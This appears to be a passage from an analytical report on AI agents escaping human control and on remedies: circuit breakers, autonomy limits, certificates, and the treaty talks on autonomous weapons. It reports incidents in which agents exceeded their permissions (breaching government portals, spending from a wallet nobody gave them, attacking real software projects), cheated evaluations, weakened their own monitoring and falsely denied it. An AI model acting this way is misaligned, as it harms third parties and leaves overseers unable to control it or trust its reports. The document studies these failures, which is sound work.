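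Developers who test AI agents have mostly given up direct control as well, and some coders let their agents approve their own actions. The harm so far has been much less serious than a fatal crash, but it can go unnoticed for months.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published a page of 19 cases in which its agents did things nobody had authorised. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. It set up the page after its agents broke into the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face in July.

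In one case that OpenAI rated critical, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. In another, an agent paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it. Both agents questioned in their written reasoning whether this was ethical or permitted, then went ahead. The second decided the money was "effectively abandoned". In October an AI model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings.

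An automated grader marked some of the hospital-data agent's answers correct. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist quoted by Forlini, thinks such graders rewarded successful cheating in earlier training, which would make further cheating more likely. OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring and blocked live internet access during training and evaluation.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

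Starting in mid-May, OpenAI's agents made over 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, where they swapped tips on cheating in their evaluations, according to Fortune (2026). Outside researchers made this public. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the case because it was similar to others it had already shared (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

On 20 October OpenAI described two further cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reports that OpenAI thought the cause might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

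### Incidents with Claude models

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to hide anything.

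The false information about the simulation makes these cases less alarming than they sound. People told they were in an exercise might also misread the warning signs. But in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported unintended actions by Claude on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

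The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran the July test that Christiano later used as his main example. During the test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had allowed internet access and turned off the safeguards against misuse for hacking. The institute says no harm resulted.

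The institute then replayed the scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better recognition of tests.

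The table gives the delays for incidents with published dates.

| Incident | Delay | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents edit a German wiki | About two months of activity from mid-May; public in September | Over 15,000 unwanted edits |
| OpenAI agent spends cryptocurrency | 26 June to September | A payment from somebody else's wallet |
| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal | June to September, when the government was told | Minor, according to the prime minister |
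| Claude model sends police a false tip about unsolved murders | About two months from July | The tip was marked as spam |

An agent that acts once a minute takes about 96,000 actions between 26 June and 1 September. Developers who find a bad action that late may still learn from it, but they had no effective control over it at the time.

Counts of such incidents depend heavily on who reports them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models. METR warns that companies may have failed to report or even notice worse cases. A company that looks harder for incidents and publishes more of them will seem to have less controllable agents.

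### An experiment on missing rules

Real incidents rarely show which circumstance made an agent fail. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied three possible causes separately. They gave five AI models ordinary office and engineering tasks with simulated tools, so no real system was at risk.

- **Pressure:** the instructions did or did not include a deadline or another reason to hurry.
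- **Weakened constraints:** the agent either kept its full instructions or worked from a summary of its progress that left out what it must not do.
- **Unsafe opportunity:** a tool for doing something forbidden did or did not become available partway through.

The agent could always finish the task in a permitted way. It failed if it took an unauthorised action that had an effect in the simulation, but not if it only considered one. Each of the five models did six types of task under eight combinations of conditions, with five repetitions of each, for a total of 1,200 runs.

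| | No unsafe opportunity | Unsafe opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| **Full constraints** | 0% failed | 9.3% failed |
| **Weakened constraints** | 0% failed | 55% failed |

The usual measure of an interaction is how much the effect of one cause changes when the other is present:

(55 − 9.3) − (0 − 0) = 45.7 percentage points

This number results partly from the design. An agent cannot fail without a tool that can do something forbidden, so the first column had to be zero. The main finding is in the second column, where removing the constraints made failure about six times as common.

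Ying and colleagues also tested agents on ten new types of task. Every run put the agent under pressure and gave it a chance to act unsafely. Agents with weakened constraints failed in 62% of runs, and agents with full constraints never failed. On four of these task types, the agent's memory was shortened to a summary. Agents failed in 87% of runs when the summary dropped the constraints and in none when it kept them.

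In one task, an agent prepares to restore an earlier version of a company's software but must wait for a manager's approval. If a summary of its work mentions the goal and the earlier version but leaves out the need for approval, the agent restores that version without waiting. Summaries tend to omit such rules because a list of what the agent has done and still has to do makes sense without them.

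This is a plausible route to sudden failure. An agent could lose a rule and behave perfectly for hours, until it first gets a tool that the rule covers. Anyone watching only its actions would see no decline beforehand. However, the experiment could not reveal a tipping point, because each condition was either on or off. If an agent lost its rules one at a time and gained tools one at a time, its failure rate might rise smoothly.

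### How much pressure matters

Pressure raised the overall failure rate by 3.2 percentage points, from 14.5% to 17.7%. That average includes the half of the runs where failure was impossible. Among runs where the agent could act unsafely, pressure added about 1.3 points when the agent had its full constraints and 11.4 points when it did not. The larger effect is barely distinguishable from chance, and one of the five models failed slightly less often under pressure.

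Competition could cause many failures even if telling an agent to hurry had no effect. Ying and colleagues put pressure on the agent in this way, but the pressures described earlier act on the people who decide what an agent may do. A company racing a rival may give its agents more tools, let them run longer between checks and spend less time testing how they summarise their instructions. Those decisions create the two conditions that mattered most.

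The experiment also explains only some of the real incidents. Its agents rarely broke the constraints when they had them in full, but several agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had encountered a restriction or written about it shortly before ignoring it. In the British replay, more information about the target didn't reduce the attacks. Ying and colleagues deliberately removed the rules from the summaries, so they did not measure how often summaries omit rules in ordinary use.

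### From recoverable failures to lasting ones

People recovered from all these incidents by stopping the tests, cutting off internet access or changing the monitoring, and the agents did not prevent this. A lasting loss of control would require effects that people could no longer reverse by the time they discovered them.

In today's incidents, most of the agents were apparently trying to finish a task or get a good score, and they left enough evidence for somebody to reconstruct what they had done. This is some reason to doubt that the incidents are early attempts at the takeover Christiano fears.

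The long delays are more worrying. Taking two or three months to discover a false police tip is tolerable because the tip does no more damage in the third month than in the first. People would have far less time to discover an agent that could copy itself to computers outside its developer's control. Recovery has depended partly on what the agents could not do or did not try to do.

METR reached a similar judgement about Anthropic's models in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that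 Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

If METR is right, each more capable model removes some of the protection, and the incident record does not guarantee that safeguards will improve at the same rate. They can improve, as when OpenAI replayed earlier cases of misbehaviour with new monitoring, which caught considerably more of them. OpenAI judged the cases the monitoring still missed to be minor. But the replay used cases that the company already knew about.

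Recovery depends on monitoring, so the two cases of weakened monitoring are the most relevant to lasting loss of control, even though they apparently did little damage. Suppose a monitor catches nine of every ten bad actions, and an agent changes a setting so that the monitor catches only one. Nine in ten bad actions now get through instead of one in ten, but the number of alarms falls by almost 90%, which a manager could easily mistake for better behaviour.

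## Limits on autonomy and ways to take control back

A remedy has to fit the way people lost control. An alarm, for example, doesn't help someone who has no time to act on it or who can no longer do the job by hand. Nearly all remedies also slow operations down, so the armies and companies under the most pressure have the strongest reasons to drop them.

### Limits on place, duration and target

People who can't supervise a machine closely can still limit what it might do alone. The ICRC wants limits on an autonomous weapon's targets and on the duration, scale and area of its use, and it wants armies to use such weapons only where there are no civilians. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains that older systems were easier to control because the user was next to the weapon and could see conditions change, and because the weapon reacted only to something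 simple, such as a projectile in the sky.

How many hits a drone loses when its search area shrinks depends on what the commander knows. If targets and harmless look-alikes are equally common everywhere, halving the area halves both the hits and the mistakes. But if a quarter of the area contains 80% of the targets and 20% of the look-alikes, confining the drone to that quarter loses one hit in five and avoids four mistakes in five. An army with good reconnaissance therefore loses fewer hits under tight limits than an army without it.

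Jamming weakens these limits less than it weakens supervision, because the limits are stored on the weapon itself. A timer needs no radio link, but a map boundary works only if the drone knows its position, and jamming can also disrupt satellite navigation. Tactical pressure mainly affects the person who sets the limits. An enemy who works out the boundary can stay outside it, which gives the commander a reason to widen it.

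Limits on target type address the problem that a target's status can change after launch. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while but carries only civilians again by the time of the strike. The limit to military objects could put Ukraine at a disadvantage if Ukraine let software choose targets on Russian supply routes, because it would exclude civilian lorries carrying army fuel. Such a lorry is a lawful target only because of its use, and a drone's camera may not show what it carries.

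For a software agent, the equivalent limits are the files it can open, the accounts it can use and the time before its access expires. These limits barely slow the agent when the task is predictable, but somebody has to check that they work. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the testers wrongly believed they had confined the models to a simulation. They could have caught the error by trying once to reach an outside website before each run.

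### Automatic pauses

A circuit breaker stops a machine when a measured quantity passes a limit, without waiting for a person to decide. The trading pause of May 2010 worked this way. Knight Capital had a limit, but no breaker to stop trading automatically when the limit was passed. The designer has to choose what to measure, where to set the limit, what the machine does while stopped and who may restart it. The machine should also be unable to change the breaker, since OpenAI's agents have weakened monitoring that they could change.

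A circuit breaker's limit can often be fairly loose. Imagine a coding agent that deletes ten files an hour on average, at random moments, and works 40 hours a week. A breaker that trips at the 16th deletion in an hour would stop it needlessly about twice a week, while one that trips at the 21st would do so about three times a year. If the agent malfunctioned and deleted ten files a minute, the looser limit would let it run for another half a minute and delete five more files. Breakers work against runaway repetition, but neither of these would stop the agent from deleting a single critical file, such as the customer database. A single irreversible action like that needs approval beforehand.

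A circuit breaker that seldom trips costs a company almost nothing, so companies should be fairly willing to keep it under commercial pressure. Exchanges can also stop trading for everyone at once, so no firm falls behind its competitors by stopping. A military that pauses alone, however, gives its enemy time to act. Two navies facing each other in peacetime might still accept breakers that make their drone boats withdraw after firing once, because both would gain from avoiding an accidental war, but no commander would accept a pause in the middle of a missile attack.

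### Spare staff and manual practice

Pauses are of little use unless someone is free to take over and remembers how. Using the earlier figures, one operator can run ten drones with no time to spare, or seven with 30% of the time spare. Keeping that spare time means a fleet of 70 drones needs ten operators instead of seven. Practice also takes time. If a developer does one task in 20 by hand, and that task takes four times as long as it would with an agent, the work takes 15% longer overall.

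Organizations tend to drop both remedies under pressure, because managers see the cost every day but the benefit only in an emergency. Uber went from two operators per car to one, and the US Army let its Patriot crews' skills with aircraft decline for 12 years. Ukraine would find it very hard to keep spare pilots even if it wanted to.

Rules that apply to every competitor can keep operators in practice. Airline pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators because regulators require it, so no airline can gain an advantage by skipping it. Armies can also practise in peacetime by switching off the automation during exercises they would hold anyway.

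### A model of when to take over

Staff who can take over must still decide when to do so and when to hand the work back. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of balancing costs. In its model, either a person directs a project, such as a piece of software, with AI help, or an AI agent works on it alone.

The agent's errors come in clusters. For example, a coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result may then mislead it again. At any moment,

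error rate = baseline rate + the fading effects of past errors

Errors follow what statisticians call a Hawkes process, meaning that they occur at a baseline rate and each error makes further errors more likely. While a person is in charge, the supervisor chooses how much effort to put into checking, which weakens the effects of past errors but doesn't change the baseline rate. Whether the person or the AI is in charge, the supervisor also chooses how urgently to switch to the other.

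This urgency is a rate, written ν. The average wait for a switch is 1/ν, and the chance that it happens within a time h is

1 − e^(−νh)

At a switching rate of 0.5 a minute, the average wait is two minutes, and the chance of switching within the first minute is only 39%. The model therefore covers how to divide supervision over a long project. Yan and colleagues say that critical incidents may need an immediate override, which the model leaves out.

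The supervisor benefits from good work, but the person's time, the checking, erratic results and each handover reduce that benefit. Under these assumptions, a recent burst of errors can justify taking over and continuing to check even after the project looks healthy again. As time passes without more errors, it makes sense to check less and hand back control.

Yan and colleagues trained a program to make these choices in a simulation and compared it with an approximate benchmark that had access to the hidden error rates. The program achieved about 93% of the benchmark's improvement over leaving the agent alone, and about 75% of the benchmark's improvement over keeping a person in charge throughout. When a person was in charge at the start, a version that was given the number of past errors but not their timing did worse than keeping the person in charge throughout.

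The share of time a person was in control varied greatly with how strongly errors clustered. When the agent started in charge, a person was in control 0.9% of the time if past errors had half their normal effect, 46.4% if they had their normal effect, and 73.6% if they had one and a half times their normal effect.

The fixed cost of human control mattered about as much. Raising it from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal level cut the human share from 76.0% to 13.7%, and errors rose. This is a small-scale example of commercial pressure, in which the supervisor gives up control for a sensible reason and accepts more errors. Higher handover fees made the program more likely to stay in its starting mode, which suggests that the default matters most when handovers are difficult.

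Real logs give the clustering assumption some support. Yan and colleagues tested forecasts on 78 coding sessions containing 52 errors, and forecasts that used the history of earlier errors did better. They call this analysis exploratory. The results about control all come from the simulation, which assumes that checking works.

The model also assumes that the supervisor sees errors promptly. That is true of a failed test in a coding session, but not of the incidents that AI companies took months to find. Yan and colleagues note that such delays could make sustained supervision more valuable. The model further assumes that the supervisor's skill doesn't fade. If it did, the best policy would probably include taking over from time to time even when nothing had gone wrong.

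### Ceilings on permission

An emergency may tempt a commander to give up control by switching on an autonomous mode that the weapon already has. A permission ceiling prevents this by capping the level of autonomy at which a system may run. Its strength depends on how long it takes to remove. If the ceiling is a standing order, a commander can change it in minutes. If headquarters holds the key that unlocks the mode, the commander has to persuade somebody else first. If the manufacturer leaves out the targeting software, restoring it may take months, but leaving it out is difficult for drones that need much of the same software to steer their final approach.

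The earlier jamming example shows that a ceiling on autonomy lowers a drone's value only slightly in quiet periods, but much more when links fail often, which is when commanders most want to remove it. A pilot hits 60% of the time when the link holds, and an autonomous attempt after the link fails is worth 0.2 hits. If one link in ten fails, forbidding the autonomous attempt lowers a drone's value from 0.56 to 0.54 hits, a loss of about 4%. If half the links fail, the value drops from 0.4 to 0.3 hits, a loss of 25%.

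An order alone probably won't hold for long against that kind of pressure, although Ukraine's ban on fully autonomous attacks on people has mostly held so far. Governments should put stronger barriers in place before a crisis, when they have little to lose by doing so.

### Certificates for AI agents

Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate that would set the maximum level of autonomy for a software agent. A third-party governing body would issue it to the agent's developer, and other developers and agents could use it to learn how the agent behaves. A hospital could use the certificate to assess the risk of an agent it wants to buy. An engineer combining several agents could see which ones stop for approval.

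The main advantage of a certificate is that an independent body issues it, since a developer grading its own agent has a reason to describe it as more closely supervised than it is. The certificate would have to cover the agent's settings and tools as well as the model, because changing one word in a program can remove the human from every exchange. Retesting would then cause most of the delay. If a developer updates its agent every month and retesting takes two weeks, customers must either wait two weeks for each update or use an uncertified version.

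The levels also don't guarantee human oversight, because Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the request, human or AI. An agent certified at level 4, where the user approves consequential actions, might get all its approvals from another agent. A certificate meant to protect human control would have to state that a person gives the approval, and ideally how many requests that person handles in an hour.

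Competing developers would keep getting certificates only if customers, insurers or governments insisted on them. Otherwise a developer could skip the delay of certification and sell to buyers who don't ask for a certificate.

### The September text on autonomous weapons

A commander's limit on autonomy applies to only one army, but a treaty could bind the enemy as well. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. On 4 September 2026, its expert group adopted a report setting out elements of a possible agreement.

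The report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that together can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the states that had insisted on keeping the word "lethal".

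This wording seems to cover a drone with a dormant autonomous mode, even if a pilot approves every strike, because it depends on what a system can do. Directive 3000.09 can exempt such a drone based on what its designers intend.

The text may cover much more than that. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) used the phrase "functionally integrated combination", but the new wording requires only that the parts operate together. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the old wording probably would not have covered the station. In a network where different sensors and programs contribute to each attack, nobody may be able to say in advance which of them belong to the weapon. The group's chair said the new phrase had the same meaning as the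 old one.

A broad definition achieves little without firm requirements, and the group removed several on its last day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying a *Washington Post* investigation, says that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text. They removed requirements that the weapons behave predictably and reliably, and that people review AI-identified targets before an attack. The revision also dropped references to explaining and tracing a system's decisions. In its August working paper, the ICRC had called the provisions on predictability and reliability essential.

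The report still says that human control and judgement are necessary to comply with international law. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The deleted requirement to review targets might have achieved less than its supporters hoped, because an officer could formally meet it by looking at a name for 20 seconds. A useful rule would also need to specify what the reviewer must check and how much time they get.

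### What states agreed in November

The CCW's member states met in Geneva in the week of 16 November to decide what to do with the report. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by an advocacy group that favours a treaty, describes how the proposal changed.

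| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

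In the final decision, states committed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but they did not agree to negotiate a treaty or settle whether the instrument will be binding. The conference's Swiss chair called this a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

### The positions and their reasons

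The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) favours a "two-tier approach" that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrict the rest. Its working paper gives three reasons for banning weapons that target people. First, the ICRC can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they would not create a serious risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Second, police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort. Third, they could spread to armed groups and criminals. The campaign for a ban has continued since the November decision, and the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog published another call for one on 3 December.

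The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon. They want to act quickly mainly because the weapons are spreading while the talks continue. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". These states also want to prevent or limit killing by machines for which no human is accountable.

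The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a binding agreement. ABC News says that Russia and the United States want a freer hand to develop such weapons. The United States had already voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI because it feared the resolution could lead to a global governance regime, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In Geneva, Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised the delegation to agree to any negotiations.

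Opponents have a serious argument that a ban could bind the countries that obey it and leave the others ahead. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called restraint in military AI a "prisoner's dilemma" when the United States and China declined to back even a non-binding statement, BTW Media reported. But the dilemma is also a reason to negotiate, since both sides would do better under a limit they could verify, which they can't reach if they refuse to discuss binding rules.

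Requiring consensus makes agreement hard even without determined opponents. If each of the 128 states independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a text, it would pass only 28% of the time. The states that want a treaty could write one elsewhere, as others did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they would leave. A treaty without the main military powers could still make autonomous weapons harder to sell and less respectable to use, but its members may leave when they feel threatened.

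### Anthropic's delay

Companies can restrain themselves much faster than 128 governments can agree. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

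*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay. A small effect is plausible, because Anthropic's rivals keep training models and its own researchers keep working on methods that the delayed model can use.

The delay is a fair test of whether one company can slow the whole field, and on this estimate one company hardly can. It also shows that a leading company can withstand a short pause, though six weeks is too short to show how long Anthropic would hold back if it began losing customers. The pause was also meant to do more than postpone training. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its models harder to steal or its training less likely to reward cheating, the pause could be worth far more than two or three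 days. Outsiders could judge that better if Anthropic published what it had fixed before training began.
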